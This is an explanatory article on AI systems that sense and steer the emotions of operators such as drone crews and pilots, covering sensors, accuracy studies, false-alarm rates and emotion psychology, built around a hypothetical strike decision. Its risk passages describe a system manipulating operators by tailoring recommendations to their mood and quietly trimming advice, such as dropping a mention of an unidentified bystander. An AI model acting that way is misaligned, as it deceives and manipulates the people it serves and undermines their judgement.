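# AI systems that monitor and steer the emotions of human operators: benefits and risks

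## What are these systems, and what can they do to the person at the controls?

Some AI systems monitor an operator's emotional state, and then try to change that state or adjust the work to suit it. Operators include pilots, drone crew members, commanders, clinicians and others who make or carry out serious decisions with the help of a technical system. The AI systems infer the operator's state from signals such as sweat, pulse, voice, gaze or brain activity. Engineers build them because people under strain make mistakes, and a machine that spotted the strain early might prevent some of them.

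These systems draw on two fields. Affective computing is the study and design of machines that detect, interpret, express or influence human emotion. Human factors engineering is the study of how people work with machines, and its researchers have tried for decades to measure an operator's moment-to-moment fitness for a task. This fitness is called the operator state, and it includes workload, fatigue, attention and emotion. A system steers an operator's emotions when it deliberately tries to change them.

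### A drone crew before a strike

In a hypothetical case, a sensor operator at a ground station is in the eighth hour of her shift. She controls an armed drone's camera and the laser that would guide its missile, and the pilot beside her would fire the missile. They are using a decision-support system, which is software that analyses a situation and recommends options to a human who decides. It has marked a man at a farmhouse as a probable combatant and recommends a strike. The mission commander wants her to confirm the target within four minutes. Her wristband shows rising stress, and her voice on the intercom has become higher and faster.

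This could have several causes. She may have noticed a small figure at the edge of the picture, possibly a child, that the software has not marked. She may still be upset about a phone call from home, or she may just be tired and have drunk a lot of coffee. Psychologists call an emotion integral when it comes from the decision at hand and incidental when it comes from something unrelated. Alarm about the figure would be integral and distress about the call incidental, while the effects of tiredness and coffee are hardly emotions at all. The wristband trace could look the same in all three cases.

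The case is invented, but researchers or companies have built something close to each of its parts.

### The loop, step by step

A closed loop measures a person, acts on the measurement, and measures again. The sensor operator already works inside one loop, in which she moves the camera, sees the result, and moves it again. The monitoring system adds a second loop around the first. Stephens, Dehais and colleagues call this arrangement a "loop upon a loop" in *Biocybernetic Adaptation Strategies*.

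The first step is sensing. *Affective Computing* (Picard, 2010) describes a wristband that records movement, temperature and skin conductance, which rises when the part of the nervous system that prepares the body for action becomes more active. The sensor operator wears a similar device, and her headset microphone picks up the pitch, pace and pauses of her speech. Software removes noise, such as that caused by arm movement, and compares the last half-minute of data with a baseline from a quiet period earlier in the shift.

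Next, the system infers the operator's state. In older designs, people write the rules by hand. One example in *Emotional privacy* (Prégent, 2026) is a rule that classifies a person as surprised if their heart rate exceeds 120, their eyes are wide and their mouth is open. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large sets of recordings, and many produce scores that change as the person reacts. For the sensor operator, the output might be "stress: 0.8".

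For the strike, though, the further inference from "she is stressed" to "she is likely to judge badly" matters more. *Equipping AI-decision-support-systems with emotional capabilities* (Tretter, 2024) proposes systems that would make this inference and warn decision-makers, including soldiers, when strong emotion is likely to impair their judgement. Such a system needs a standard for how much emotion is too much. Tretter suggests two stand-ins to use until thresholds can be set for each person and context: how emotional different people typically are in that situation, or how emotional this person typically is across many situations. These can give different results, because the sensor operator may be far above her own usual level and still calmer than most people would be in her seat four minutes before a strike.

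Then the system selects a response. The simplest design is a fixed rule that triggers the same response whenever stress passes a certain level. Stephens and colleagues also describe a planner that uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing actions when nobody can observe the true state directly. In a one-step version, let *p* be the probability that the operator's judgement is impaired. A prompt to pause brings a benefit *B* if it is impaired and does harm *C* if it is not. The expected gain is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If a needless interruption does three times as much harm as a well-timed one does good, the system should not interrupt until *p* passes 0.75. The sensors help to estimate *p*, but they cannot supply *B* and *C*, which somebody has to set in advance. Here that means assigning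 values to a lost target and to a bystander's death.

Finally, the system acts and the sensors take a new reading. This can happen fast. Boeing built a prototype for drone operators under a programme of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. Morrison, Kobus and Brown (2006) report in *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress* that the prototype took less than a second to classify the operator's state and less than a second to trigger a response. At that pace, the loop could run more than a hundred times in the sensor operator's four minutes.

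Suppose her skin conductance now falls. By the loop's measure, the response worked, but the reading could have fallen because the system helped her think clearly about the small figure or because it drew her attention away from it.

### What the system can do with its inference

The most open response is to tell the operator what the system has inferred. Tretter's proposal starts with an alert. If that is not enough, the system recommends a pause or suggests handing the decision to someone else for a while. The sensor operator might read on her screen that her stress is well above her normal level. She can then disagree with that inference, because she knows about the figure and the phone call, which are missing from the system's data.

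A system can also change the task or take it over. When automation steps in because the operator seems overloaded, engineers call it adaptive aiding. Software might keep the sensor operator's camera on the farmhouse so that she can concentrate on who is there or, more drastically, pass her controls to a colleague. US Air Force researchers call their version of the loop "sense-assess-augment". In *Augmenting human performance in remotely piloted aircraft*, Gruenwald, Middendorf and colleagues (2018) tested only the last step, with 12 people in a drone simulation. Stephens and colleagues describe a related use, in which a semi-autonomous vehicle would track the person's state to judge whether they are fit to take back control.

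A less visible option is to change the wording or timing of advice. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) built *AdaptiveCoPilot*, a cockpit guide based on a language model, and tested it with eight licensed pilots doing preflight checks in virtual reality. A head-worn near-infrared sensor tracks blood flow at the front of the brain, and a classifier rates the pilot's mental load as too low, optimal or too high. When the load is too high, the guide cuts its instructions to the essentials and relies mainly on a virtual hand that points to the next control. It adds text, speech and detail when the load is too low.

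The same could happen with the drone. If its operator is overloaded, the software might shorten "Probable combatant, 78 per cent; one person nearby not identified" to "Probable combatant", or hold back its recommendation until her pulse has settled. Shorter advice may be what she needs, but it also gives her a different basis for the decision, and she may have no way of finding out that a calmer colleague would have read the longer version.

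The remaining option is to tell a supervisor. A sponsored article from the U.S. Naval Institute, best read as marketing, describes a ship's captain who could see on a laptop whether an officer on watch was in danger of making a serious mistake under stress. UPI's *Data collecting device could make for better training of soldiers* covers software that shows commanders their soldiers' stress during exercises, so that they can check whether the exercise is stressful enough. Stephens and colleagues describe a gentler version from civil aviation, in which a flight instructor sees gauges of a trainee's attention next to the simulator video and decides what to raise in the debriefing.

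In the drone case, an amber light might appear beside the sensor operator's name on the mission commander's screen just as she says there may be a child at the farmhouse. The commander would then have to decide whether to believe the light or the operator. A story Picard tells suggests the light may carry more weight, though the person in it was not an operator. A young autistic woman was upset and started pacing, and a friend told her to stop. She said she thought the pacing helped, but he dropped his objection only later, as soon as he saw from her wristband data that her arousal had gone down while she paced. Picard concludes that objective information about emotions is much more powerful than people's own reports of their feelings. The data supported the woman in this story, but in a ground station they could as easily lead a commander to dismiss an operator's warning.

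A fifth kind of response, so far only proposed, would act on the body directly. US special operations forces have begun to use a wearable system with 25 sensors that tracks heart rate, signs of stress and fatigue, and hazards in the surroundings. Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), in *Moving at WARP Speed Toward Developing the Cyborg Soldier*, suggest connecting it to automatic stimulation of the vagus nerve, which runs from the brain to the heart and lungs and helps control the stress response. The device would calm soldiers without any conscious action from them.

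That would be steering in the most literal sense. The other responses may or may not count as steering. Software that holds a camera steady makes the work easier, and if it also calms the operator, that is a side effect. A message that tells her to breathe slowly is an attempt at emotion regulation, the psychologists' term for any effort to change which emotion a person has, how strong it is or how it shows. People often regulate their own emotions by reappraisal, which means thinking about the situation differently. A system would be using the same method if it told the operator that "a fast pulse can sharpen your focus."

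### Emotion, workload and fatigue

Researchers often describe emotions on two scales. Arousal is how activated body and mind are, from drowsy to agitated, and valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. Terror and delight are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. Skin conductance measures arousal but not valence. The woman in Picard's story had her highest peaks during the talk she gave that evening, not during the delay that had upset her beforehand. Nobody could tell from the peaks alone whether she was dreading the talk or enjoying it.

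Workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up. Fatigue reduces that capacity, and attention is where it is directed. Workload is distinct from emotion, so an operator can be overloaded without being upset. A sensor operator who has watched an empty road for five hours can be underloaded, exhausted and miserable.

Stephens and colleagues call even workload ill-defined and compare it to a thermometer, because it is a general index that does not identify the cause. Someone who has given up on a hard task has a low workload, while a driver who is texting has a high one even on an easy drive. They prefer to track engagement, which fails when attention drifts off the task, locks on to one part of it, or cannot settle on anything. They liken this last state to panic, which may sound like an emotion, but it is detected from eyes that jump about without resting anywhere,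 so the measurement is still one of attention.

People often blur these distinctions when they describe what they have built. Schwarz, Fuchs and Flemisch (2014) observed that designers had often equated the user's state with workload, although fatigue, awareness of the situation and emotion are separate and affect one another. People also often describe systems that deal with workload as if they dealt with emotion. The DARPA programme that funded Boeing's prototype had "under stress" in its name, and Avionics (2005) ran an interview about it under the heading "empathetic avionics". Yet the programme's four prototypes addressed attention, sensory input, working memory and, for drone operators, executive function (the ability to take in and coordinate many pieces of information), not emotion. Wen and colleagues say they pared down their guidance partly to keep pilots calm, though their sensor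 measures mental load. Voice analysis is also easy to mistake for emotion detection, since a flat or hurried voice sounds like a mood, but *Passive, Real-Time Voice-based Fatigue Monitoring for Pilots*, by Liu and Seiilova-Olson, presents a product that detects fatigue.

A good result from one kind of system may not hold for another. For example, even if help given at moments of high workload improves performance, help triggered by fear or anger may not.

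### How the field developed

In the 1970s DARPA, then called ARPA, ran a Biocybernetics programme to test whether brain waves could control military devices and indicate how a user was performing. According to *The Emergence of Augmented Cognition*, a history on the website of the later programme manager Dylan Schmorrow, computing and neuroscience were too immature for the results to reach production systems. The two modern lines of work both took shape in 1995. Picard, an engineer at MIT, defined affective computing as computing that "relates to, arises from, and deliberately influences emotion". At NASA, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, switched a set of tasks between manual and automatic modes according to the operator's brain waves. They compared indices of engagement by running the loop in both directions,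 reasoning that a good index should keep the system stable when the switching counteracted changes in engagement and make it unstable when the switching amplified them. The best index was beta/(alpha + theta), the power of the faster brain waves divided by that of two slower bands. DARPA's Augmented Cognition programme followed in 2001 and had its four prototypes by 2006. Emotion recognition meanwhile moved from still photographs of faces to systems that combine face, voice, heartbeat and text, and general-purpose language models took up the task as well. In May 2024, as Prégent recounts, an OpenAI researcher asked ChatGPT at a company event to assess his emotions from his face, and it replied that he seemed cheerful and perhaps a little excited. Without any wearable sensor, a model of this kind can hold a conversation with an operator, infer a mood from her words and tone, and adjust its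 next sentence.

### The risks

One risk is manipulation. A system that reads an operator's mood can fit its recommendations to that mood, and Tretter warns that it could then nudge people towards particular decisions with unusual precision. Another risk is dependence, because an operator whom the system always calms or relieves may lose the habit of noticing and managing her own state. The last risk is that responsibility shifts. If the sensor operator expects others to blame her doubts on stress, she may defer to the machine, and it becomes hard to say whose decision the strike was.

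## How accurately can a machine tell what an operator feels?

All these risks grow when the system misreads the operator. Machines detect physical arousal fairly well, at least in a laboratory. They are much worse at telling which emotion a person feels, and researchers have hardly tested whether machines can tell when an emotion is about to impair an operator's judgement.

### What each signal can show

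| Signal | What it can indicate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The visible expression, and how onlookers would describe it | Whether the person feels what the face suggests |
| Voice | Agitation, from pitch, loudness and pace | Whether the speaker is upset, in a hurry or talking over engine noise |
| Heart rate and its variability | Arousal and physical effort | Whether the cause is fear, excitement or a flight of stairs |
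| Skin conductance | Arousal, through small changes in sweat | Whether the feeling is pleasant, and whether the room is hot |
| Pupil and gaze | Mental effort and the direction of attention | Which emotion is present; light also changes the pupil |
| Brain activity | Workload, engagement and the brain's reaction to a mistake | Which emotion is present; movement and electrical noise disturb the signal |
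| Typed text | Valence, if the writer puts feelings into words | Anything the writer leaves out |
| Hand movement | How fast, forceful and smooth the movement is | Whether emotion, haste or the task itself explains it |

Arousal is easier to detect than a named emotion because many emotions change the body in the same way. Fear, anger and delight can all speed up the heart, make the palms sweat and widen the pupils. A sensor can measure that shared response, but to name the emotion a system also needs information about what the person thinks is happening. Lin, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality*, reviewed 82 papers on virtual- and augmented-reality systems that use body signals. They point out that a raised heart rate may indicate anxiety in a therapy program and excitement in a game. The designers can guess which it is because they built the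 situation. At a ground station, the setting doesn't identify the emotion, since an operator could plausibly feel either.

Facial expressions once seemed to offer a way around this problem. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that each of a few basic emotions has its own facial pattern, the same in every population, and engineers liked the theory because they could program it. As Prégent recounts, they trained early systems on still pictures of faces, often of people acting out emotions. In 2016, Amazon and Microsoft launched services that classified faces by emotion, and Microsoft claimed that people express these emotions the same way across cultures.

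In an extensive 2019 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found no one-to-one match between facial movements and emotions. They concluded that expressions are "considerably more variable and dependent on context" than the basic-emotion view allows. Barrett had earlier illustrated the problem with a close-up of Serena Williams, who seems to be screaming in terror but had just won the 2008 US Open.

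The review remains the classic statement of the problem, but it dealt with the face. Later systems that combine several signals and train on video of spontaneous behaviour avoid some of the early faults. A more basic difficulty remains, because someone still has to label the examples with the correct emotion.

### Where the right answers come from

Engineers need labelled examples to train a classifier. The label can come from the emotion an actor was told to portray, the judgment of people who watched the recording, the person's own report, or the task, as when an experimenter sets hard arithmetic problems and labels the whole period as stress. The classifier learns to reproduce whichever label it is given, so if onlookers label a tired operator as angry, the output "angry" counts as correct.

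In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained a speech model on podcast clips rated by outside listeners, then ran it on 273 monologues by other speakers, who had rated their own feelings straight after talking. Their measure of agreement is 1 when two sets of ratings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. On arousal, the model's agreement was 0.48 with outside observers but 0.03 with the speakers themselves. Models that worked from the transcripts did better on valence, but their agreement still fell from above 0.6 with observers to about 0.3 with the speakers. The observers' own ratings matched the speakers' no better, with agreement of about zero for arousal and 0.3 for valence.

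This complicates the claim that arousal is easy to read. A sensor can measure arousal in the body, and listeners can agree on how agitated a voice sounds, but neither may match how agitated the speaker feels. Speakers can also misjudge their own state, because people overlook their own tension. *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, 2025) notes that felt stress and bodily stress are only modestly related. A score of 0.8 from the sensor operator's wristband could accurately reflect her sweat gland activity but not how she feels.

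A language model's estimates of valence agreed much better with speakers' own ratings when people talked about something that mattered to them. El-Tawil and her co-authors had the same model score each monologue for its personal significance to the speaker. Agreement was 0.8 for the most significant monologues and close to zero for the least significant. Much of what a drone crew says on the intercom is procedural, such as headings, altitudes and confirmations, so it would probably score low for personal significance.

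Emotions are also hard to read from written messages. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, some of which included pictures. Strangers and five language models then labelled the same posts. The researchers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a rater both for finding the writer's emotions and for not adding others. The models averaged 0.40, while the human raters scored between 0.28 and 0.32. The models also agreed with one another more than the human raters did. Although these models are old by now, that finding probably still matters, because two models that agree may simply share a mistake.

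### What the best systems achieve

Newer language models do better than chance at judging people's emotions on video, though not by a huge margin. *E³mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on questions about 2,524 videos. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given the pictures without the sound, correctly answered 70.4 per cent of the questions about emotions expressed in a single video, where guessing would give about 40 per cent. On questions that compared two such videos, the best model reached only 55 per cent. The combined votes of five smaller models had correlations of roughly 0.73 with viewers' ratings of both valence and arousal.

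The correct answers here came from viewers, not from the people in the videos. GPT-5.4 had also drafted emotion labels that human checkers then verified, which may have helped its score. The videos came from eight existing collections, so some could have been in the models' training data. Models released since then may well score higher, but their scores would still measure how well they agree with viewers.

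Other tests give similar results. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), GPT-5 scored 54 per cent in English and 63 per cent in Chinese on objective tests of emotional understanding, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57 and 64 per cent. People at work may be harder to read than the people in benchmark clips. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), models that processed video of real parliamentary speeches rated the speakers' arousal inaccurately. They were also less reliable at judging how positive or negative a speech was from the video than from the transcript alone.

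Wearable sensors can appear very accurate in laboratory tests. In *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors* (2025), 35 students completed three stressful tasks while wearing several devices. The researchers tested each classifier on a student whose data it had not trained on. With a Garmin sports watch, the best score for detecting stress from mental arithmetic was 0.961, where 0.5 is chance. This means the classifier would rank a randomly chosen stressed moment above a randomly chosen calm one about 96% of the time.

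Detecting stress in daily life is much harder. Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues built a stress detector for a Fitbit watch that uses heartbeat, skin conductance and skin temperature. They trained it on 45 people who went through a mock job interview and a surprise arithmetic test by video call. They tested it on 87 people, including those 45, who wore the watch for a week and answered questions about their stress several times a day. All 87 worked at Google, which makes the watch.

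The watch's accuracy in daily life was 0.85, but it detected only 47 per cent of the time that wearers called stressful, and only 47 per cent of the time it flagged was stressful by their account. These figures imply that roughly one labelled minute in seven was stressful, so a watch that never reported stress would also have been right about 85 per cent of the time. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure because it gives stressful and calm minutes equal weight. On that measure the watch scored 0.69, compared with 0.63 when the researchers shuffled its detections at random, so it beat chance by much less than the 0.85 suggests. Chance was above 0.5 because a detection counted as correct if it came within ten minutes of reported stress.

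Laboratory scores also depend on how the training data is labelled. The researchers marked a minute as stressful if the signals looked like the start of a stress response, so the classifier learned a pattern that they had picked out by eye from the same signals. They did this because the conventional labels, which count the whole interview as stress and the whole rest period as calm, led the classifier to pick up broad differences between the two periods and less of what happens when stress begins. The conventional labels still raised the score from 0.79 to 0.87, on the same scale as the Garmin result, so a high laboratory score can reflect those broad differences.

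### Reading emotion from a robotic arm

Qi, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to an operator's work in *Inferring Operator Emotions from a Motion-Controlled Robotic Arm*. Ten university students steered a robotic arm by moving a gloved hand in front of motion-capture cameras. They traced shapes and made gestures such as waving while listening to recordings they had chosen to make themselves joyful, pleased, sad or annoyed, and they also did the tasks in a neutral state. After each task, an interviewer checked whether the student had felt the intended emotion, and the students' own reports became the emotion labels.

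Using only the movements of the arm, the software identified the right state out of five 83.3 per cent of the time when it had trained on data from the same student, and 76.5 per cent of the time when it had not. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. A classifier that used the students' heartbeat was right only 56.6 per cent of the time, probably because the recordings were short and the students were moving.

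These figures are impressive for such an indirect signal, but they should be read with caution. The students moved while their recordings were playing, so the software may have detected the tempo of a song rather than the feeling it produced. The induced emotions were also all unrelated to the task, so the results cannot show whether the software would recognise an operator's alarm at something on the screen. Without a personal model, accuracy fell most for annoyance, from 91 per cent to 68 per cent, and annoyance presumably matters more for safety than contentment does. Qi and colleagues suggest that such software might one day smooth an emotional operator's movements or even take control away, which would make a misreading far more serious than a wrong label.

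### From the laboratory to the cockpit

Gaetan, Dousset and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive Workload and Psychophysiological Parameters During Multitask Activity in Helicopter Pilots*, write that predictive models made in the laboratory do not transfer to more realistic situations. The study they cite for this compared simulated and real driving. The claim would count strongly against cockpit monitoring if it rested on flight data.

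Gaetan and colleagues monitored six helicopter pilots in a full-flight simulator during a routine mission and then an extreme one, with failures, low fuel and storms. One pilot's skin conductance fell as his workload rose, the opposite of the pattern a simple stress detector relies on. He spent a third of the extreme mission at the top of the workload scale, misjudged a distance and hit a platform pylon, yet he reported mostly positive emotions. Another seemed relaxed and happy while he missed a low fuel level and engine failures. A system designed to detect distress could easily have classed both men as fit. Gaetan and colleagues conclude that a generic crew assistant based on a few such measures is still "rather a utopia".

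More recent tests in real aircraft are more encouraging, at least for brain signals. McGuire and Moshfeghi (2025), in *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment*, put sensors on nine commercial pilots, who did tasks on a tablet while somebody else flew the plane. The flights included spirals at twice normal gravity. The tablet logged every mistake, so the labels did not depend on anyone's opinion. Using brain waves, the classifier told mistakes from error-free moments with 87.8 per cent accuracy in the air and 89.2 per cent on the ground. It still reached 86.8 per cent in flight when the researchers tested it on a pilot whose data they had left out of the training. Eye tracking reached 82.5 per cent, though only four pilots could use it. Heartbeat data reached 51.5 per cent, barely better than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

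So laboratory methods can work in the air. But this system detects mistakes, partly from the brain's reaction just after one, and does not measure whether the pilot is afraid. The personal models were also trained on ground and flight data together, so it is unclear how well a model trained only on ground data would have done. The 2018 paper *In silico vs. Over the Clouds* has the same limit. It reports no significant difference between a simulator and a real aircraft in how accurately a brain sensor classified pilots' memory load, but similar accuracy in two settings does not show that one model would work in both.

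Poor transfer to flight is a reasonable worry, but few studies have tested for it directly. According to *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers* (2026), most research on pilots' brain waves and workload has taken place in simulators. Transfer between tasks may be as hard as transfer between places, and an operator's shift contains many tasks. Only about 4 per cent of the workload studies covered by *Systematic Review of Experimental Paradigms and Deep Neural Networks* (2023) built models to recognise workload across different tasks.

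An operator whose workload is correctly read as high may still perform well. *Using machine learning methods and EEG to discriminate aircraft pilot cognitive workload* (2023) describes an experiment in which 21 students at the US Naval Academy flew simulated flights at three levels of difficulty. In general, the higher the workload in their brain signals, the worse they flew, but some showed higher workload and flew just as well.

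### Heat, coffee and personal baselines

Physical conditions can produce the same signals as emotion. Exercise raises the heart rate, heat makes people sweat, water from hand-washing can raise skin conductance, and a loose strap can create false spikes. The Fitbit software discards minutes in which exercise, water or a loose strap seems likely. The remaining readings are cleaner, but an operator's data could be missing during the most strenuous work. In the week of daily life, the heart signal was too noisy to measure heart-rate variability in 39 per cent of minutes.

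The watch does not adjust for caffeine. A high reading after three cups of coffee would accurately reflect the sensor operator's physical arousal, but the system would be wrong if it attributed that arousal to the strike. Better sensors would not correct that mistake, though asking her might.

Calibrating a system to each operator helps it account for differences between people. A pulse that is normal for one operator at rest may indicate strain in another, so Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues gave their models each signal both as measured and relative to the wearer's average and usual range. The robotic-arm software also performed better when trained for the individual operator. In *Measuring aviator workload using EEG* (2024), researchers set the difficulty of simulated flights separately for each aviator and got more consistent brain data than in their earlier studies, which had used the same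 levels for everyone. But calibration takes time, and a baseline can mislead. If it is recorded during a bad month, strain will look normal for that operator, and if it comes from quiet simulator sessions, almost any real mission may look like an emergency.

### Differences between groups

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups of people. Prégent cites work by the psychologist Anna Tcherkassof showing that facial expressions of emotion vary with gender and culture. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj et al., 2025) gives the examples of Japan, where social norms discourage open displays of anger, and Germany, where people tend to speak more directly. A system that learned from one group could mistake another group's restraint for calm, or its directness for anger.

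Li and colleagues found that human raters who shared a writer's age group, gender and race recognised the writer's emotions better than raters who differed on at least two of the three. Giving language models the same facts about the writer improved their labels only slightly. This evidence is indirect because the writers were social media users, not operators, but it suggests that the choice of labellers can bias a system before anyone designs a sensor.

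The operator studies are too small to settle how accurately a machine can tell what an operator feels. McGuire and Moshfeghi tested nine men, and Qi and colleagues tested ten students in their early twenties. The Fitbit study had more participants, with similar numbers of men and women, but it excluded regular tobacco users and anyone who reported a psychiatric condition. Before a crew relied on such a system, someone would need to check how often it raised false alarms for each kind of person in that crew. Such technical unreliability is also one of the concerns behind the European Union's AI Act.

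### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a system monitors 1,000 intervals of work, and the operator's judgement is impaired in 20 of them. The system has a sensitivity of 85 per cent, meaning that it detects that share of the impaired intervals, and a specificity of 85 per cent, meaning that it raises no alarm in that share of the others. This would be a good system by the standards of the studies above. It detects 17 of the 20 impaired intervals, but it also raises false alarms in 15 per cent of the 980 unimpaired ones, which is 147 intervals. About one in ten of its alarms (17 of 164) is therefore correct.

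This happens because impairment is rare. If *p* is the share of intervals with impairment, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then the share of correct alarms is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). If half of all intervals involved impairment, 85 per cent of the same system's alarms would be correct. Experiments often use a similar mix; McGuire and Moshfeghi, for instance, gave their classifiers equal numbers of mistakes and error-free moments. Their figures for brain waves in flight imply a specificity of about 88 per cent, so if mistakes filled only 2 per cent of the time, about one alarm in eight would be correct.

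Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, as the Fitbit team did after testing what users preferred. On the laboratory data, the stricter setting cut the share of calm minutes that triggered an alarm from 29 to 10 per cent, but it also cut the share of stressful minutes the watch detected from 75 to 42 per cent. In the worked example, for half the alarms to be right, the specificity would have to rise to about 98.3 per cent with no loss of sensitivity.

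Taking several readings before raising an alarm would help if the errors were independent, but often they are not, because a hot room or a strong coffee affects the next reading as well. A more promising option is to monitor only when impairment is common, such as at the end of a very long shift. If 200 of the 1,000 intervals involved impairment, the same system would raise 170 true alarms and 120 false ones, so most alarms would be right. Planning this requires knowing how common impairment is at different times. The figure of 20 in 1,000 is only an assumption, and the real one will differ between jobs.

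An alarm that is right one time in ten can still be worth having if acting on it does little harm. There are 147 needless responses for every 17 well-timed ones, so by the same calculation as for the prompt to pause, the benefit of a well-timed response has to be at least 8.6 times the harm of a needless one. A discreet message on the sensor operator's screen might meet that condition, but taking the camera away from her just as she notices a child probably would not.

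## When does emotion harm a decision, and when does a good decision need it?

Even a system that read the sensor operator's emotions perfectly would have to work out whether her alarm was making her decision worse. Psychologists have studied for decades how emotion affects decisions. Most of their volunteers were students or paid online participants choosing between gambles, so the evidence about operators is indirect. But it is enough to show that calmer people don't always make better decisions.

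In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient whose brain damage had left him with little emotional reaction to events. The man drove to the laboratory over icy roads, where other drivers braked in panic and skidded. He knew that braking was a mistake, felt no urge to do it, and got across safely. The next day Damasio offered him two dates for another appointment, and he spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each. Fear would only have made him drive worse, because he already knew what to do. But choosing a date required some sense that one option was good enough, and Damasio argued that people normally get that sense from their feelings.

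### Feelings about the decision and feelings from elsewhere

The distinction between integral and incidental emotion suggests that a system should reduce incidental emotion and leave integral emotion alone. The sensor operator's alarm about the small figure is evidence about the strike. Her distress about the phone call could affect what she does even though it isn't evidence about the strike.

Experiments show that unrelated feelings can affect choices. In *Emotion-induced loss aversion and striatal-amygdala coupling in low-anxious individuals*, researchers showed 28 people emotional faces, neutral faces or objects before they decided whether to gamble. The faces had no bearing on the money, but emotional faces increased loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, in people who were not generally anxious. A bad phone call before a decision could probably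 have a similar effect.

A system could rarely apply the policy, though, since a wristband trace can look the same whatever caused it. Integral emotion can also mislead. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's computer system recorded it climbing. Navy investigators blamed stress and the crew's unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack they expected. The crew's fear was integral because it was about the decision at hand, yet it seems to have made them worse at reading their screens.

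Knowing where an emotion came from is therefore not enough to tell whether it helps or harms a decision. An integral emotion helps when it responds to something real that the operator might otherwise neglect, and it does harm when it stops her from checking whether that thing is real.

### What fear and anger do to judgements of risk

Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so a system that measured only valence and arousal would treat them alike. *Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) predicted that they would have opposite effects on judgements of risk. Fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and out of one's control, while anger comes with more certainty about what has happened and more confidence that one can do something about it. Lerner and Keltner's appraisal-tendency framework proposed that people carry these assumptions over to whatever they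 judge next.

Four experiments compared how fearful and angry people judge risk. In the first, 75 students answered a question about a disease expected to kill 600 people, in which one programme saves 200 people for certain and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Both programmes save the same number on average, so the choice shows how willing someone is to take a risk. People prone to fear leaned towards the certain option and people prone to anger towards the gamble. In the second experiment, 601 people estimated their chances of experiencing good and bad events, and the fearful were pessimistic while the angry were about as optimistic as the happy. In the third, with 118 people, the difference between anger and fear appeared mainly for events whose certainty and controllability were ambiguous. In the fourth, researchers made people afraid or angry in the laboratory and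 found the same opposing pattern.

Researchers had cited the paper almost 5,000 times by 2022, but Lu, Efendic and Feldman could find no published direct replication. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (2025), they repeated the original paper's first three experiments with 780 Americans recruited online, using a plan they had registered in advance. They wanted a larger test partly because some of the original results had only just approached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

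The results partly supported the theory. Fearful people were more pessimistic overall, with a correlation of −0.39 between fear and optimism, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But fear had no detectable link with choosing the certain programme over the gamble. Angrier people were slightly more likely to choose the gamble, but the correlation was 0.10, so anger accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation between people. Knowing that an operator was prone to anger would barely help a commander predict which option the operator would pick.

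Lu and colleagues found that angrier people were slightly more pessimistic overall, because people prone to anger also tend to be fearful and unhappy. Among people with similar levels of fear and happiness, anger went with optimism overall, but it still went with pessimism about bad events, such as car accidents and lawsuits. Operators mostly have to judge the chances of bad events, so the popular claim that anger makes people underestimate danger has weak support for the judgments they make.

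These three experiments also measured temperament, meaning how angry or fearful people generally are. Lu and her co-authors left out the fourth, in which the researchers had made people angry or afraid, and that kind of change matters most for a monitoring system. Their results therefore neither confirm nor undermine the claim that a sudden burst of anger makes a person bolder. Engineers would need to test that claim on operators before building it into a system.

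### Rethinking a feeling or hiding it

Some ways of calming yourself work better than others. In 1998 the psychologist James Gross showed 120 people a disgusting film. He told one group to reappraise what they saw so that they would feel nothing, and another to hide any feelings they had, which psychologists call suppression. A third group just watched the film. Both strategies reduced visible signs of disgust, but reappraisal also reduced the disgust people felt, while suppression increased some signs of physical arousal.

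Suppose a system asked the sensor operator to calm down, and she responded by flattening her voice and keeping her face still. Software that analyzed her voice would classify her as calmer, although her body might be more agitated than before. A message suggesting another way to see the situation would be more likely to change what she felt.

In *Emotion Regulation and Decision Making Under Risk and Uncertainty*, Heilman, Crişan and colleagues (2010) tested whether the difference carries over to decisions. They induced fear or disgust in volunteers and compared people who reappraised their feelings with people who suppressed them. The volunteers played a balloon game, in which each pump adds money to a pot but may burst the balloon and lose the money. They also did the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks, two of which pay well at first but lose money over time.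 Reappraisal led people to pump the balloon more and to choose better decks in the early rounds, before they could say with confidence which decks were good. A second study found that everyday negative emotions also made people more cautious with the balloon, unless they happened to use reappraisal.

This result depends on the game, so it doesn't show that calming operators improves their decisions in general. Players of the balloon game usually stop pumping well before the point that would earn them the most, so almost anything that makes them bolder will raise their winnings. The same boldness would cost them money if the balloons burst sooner.

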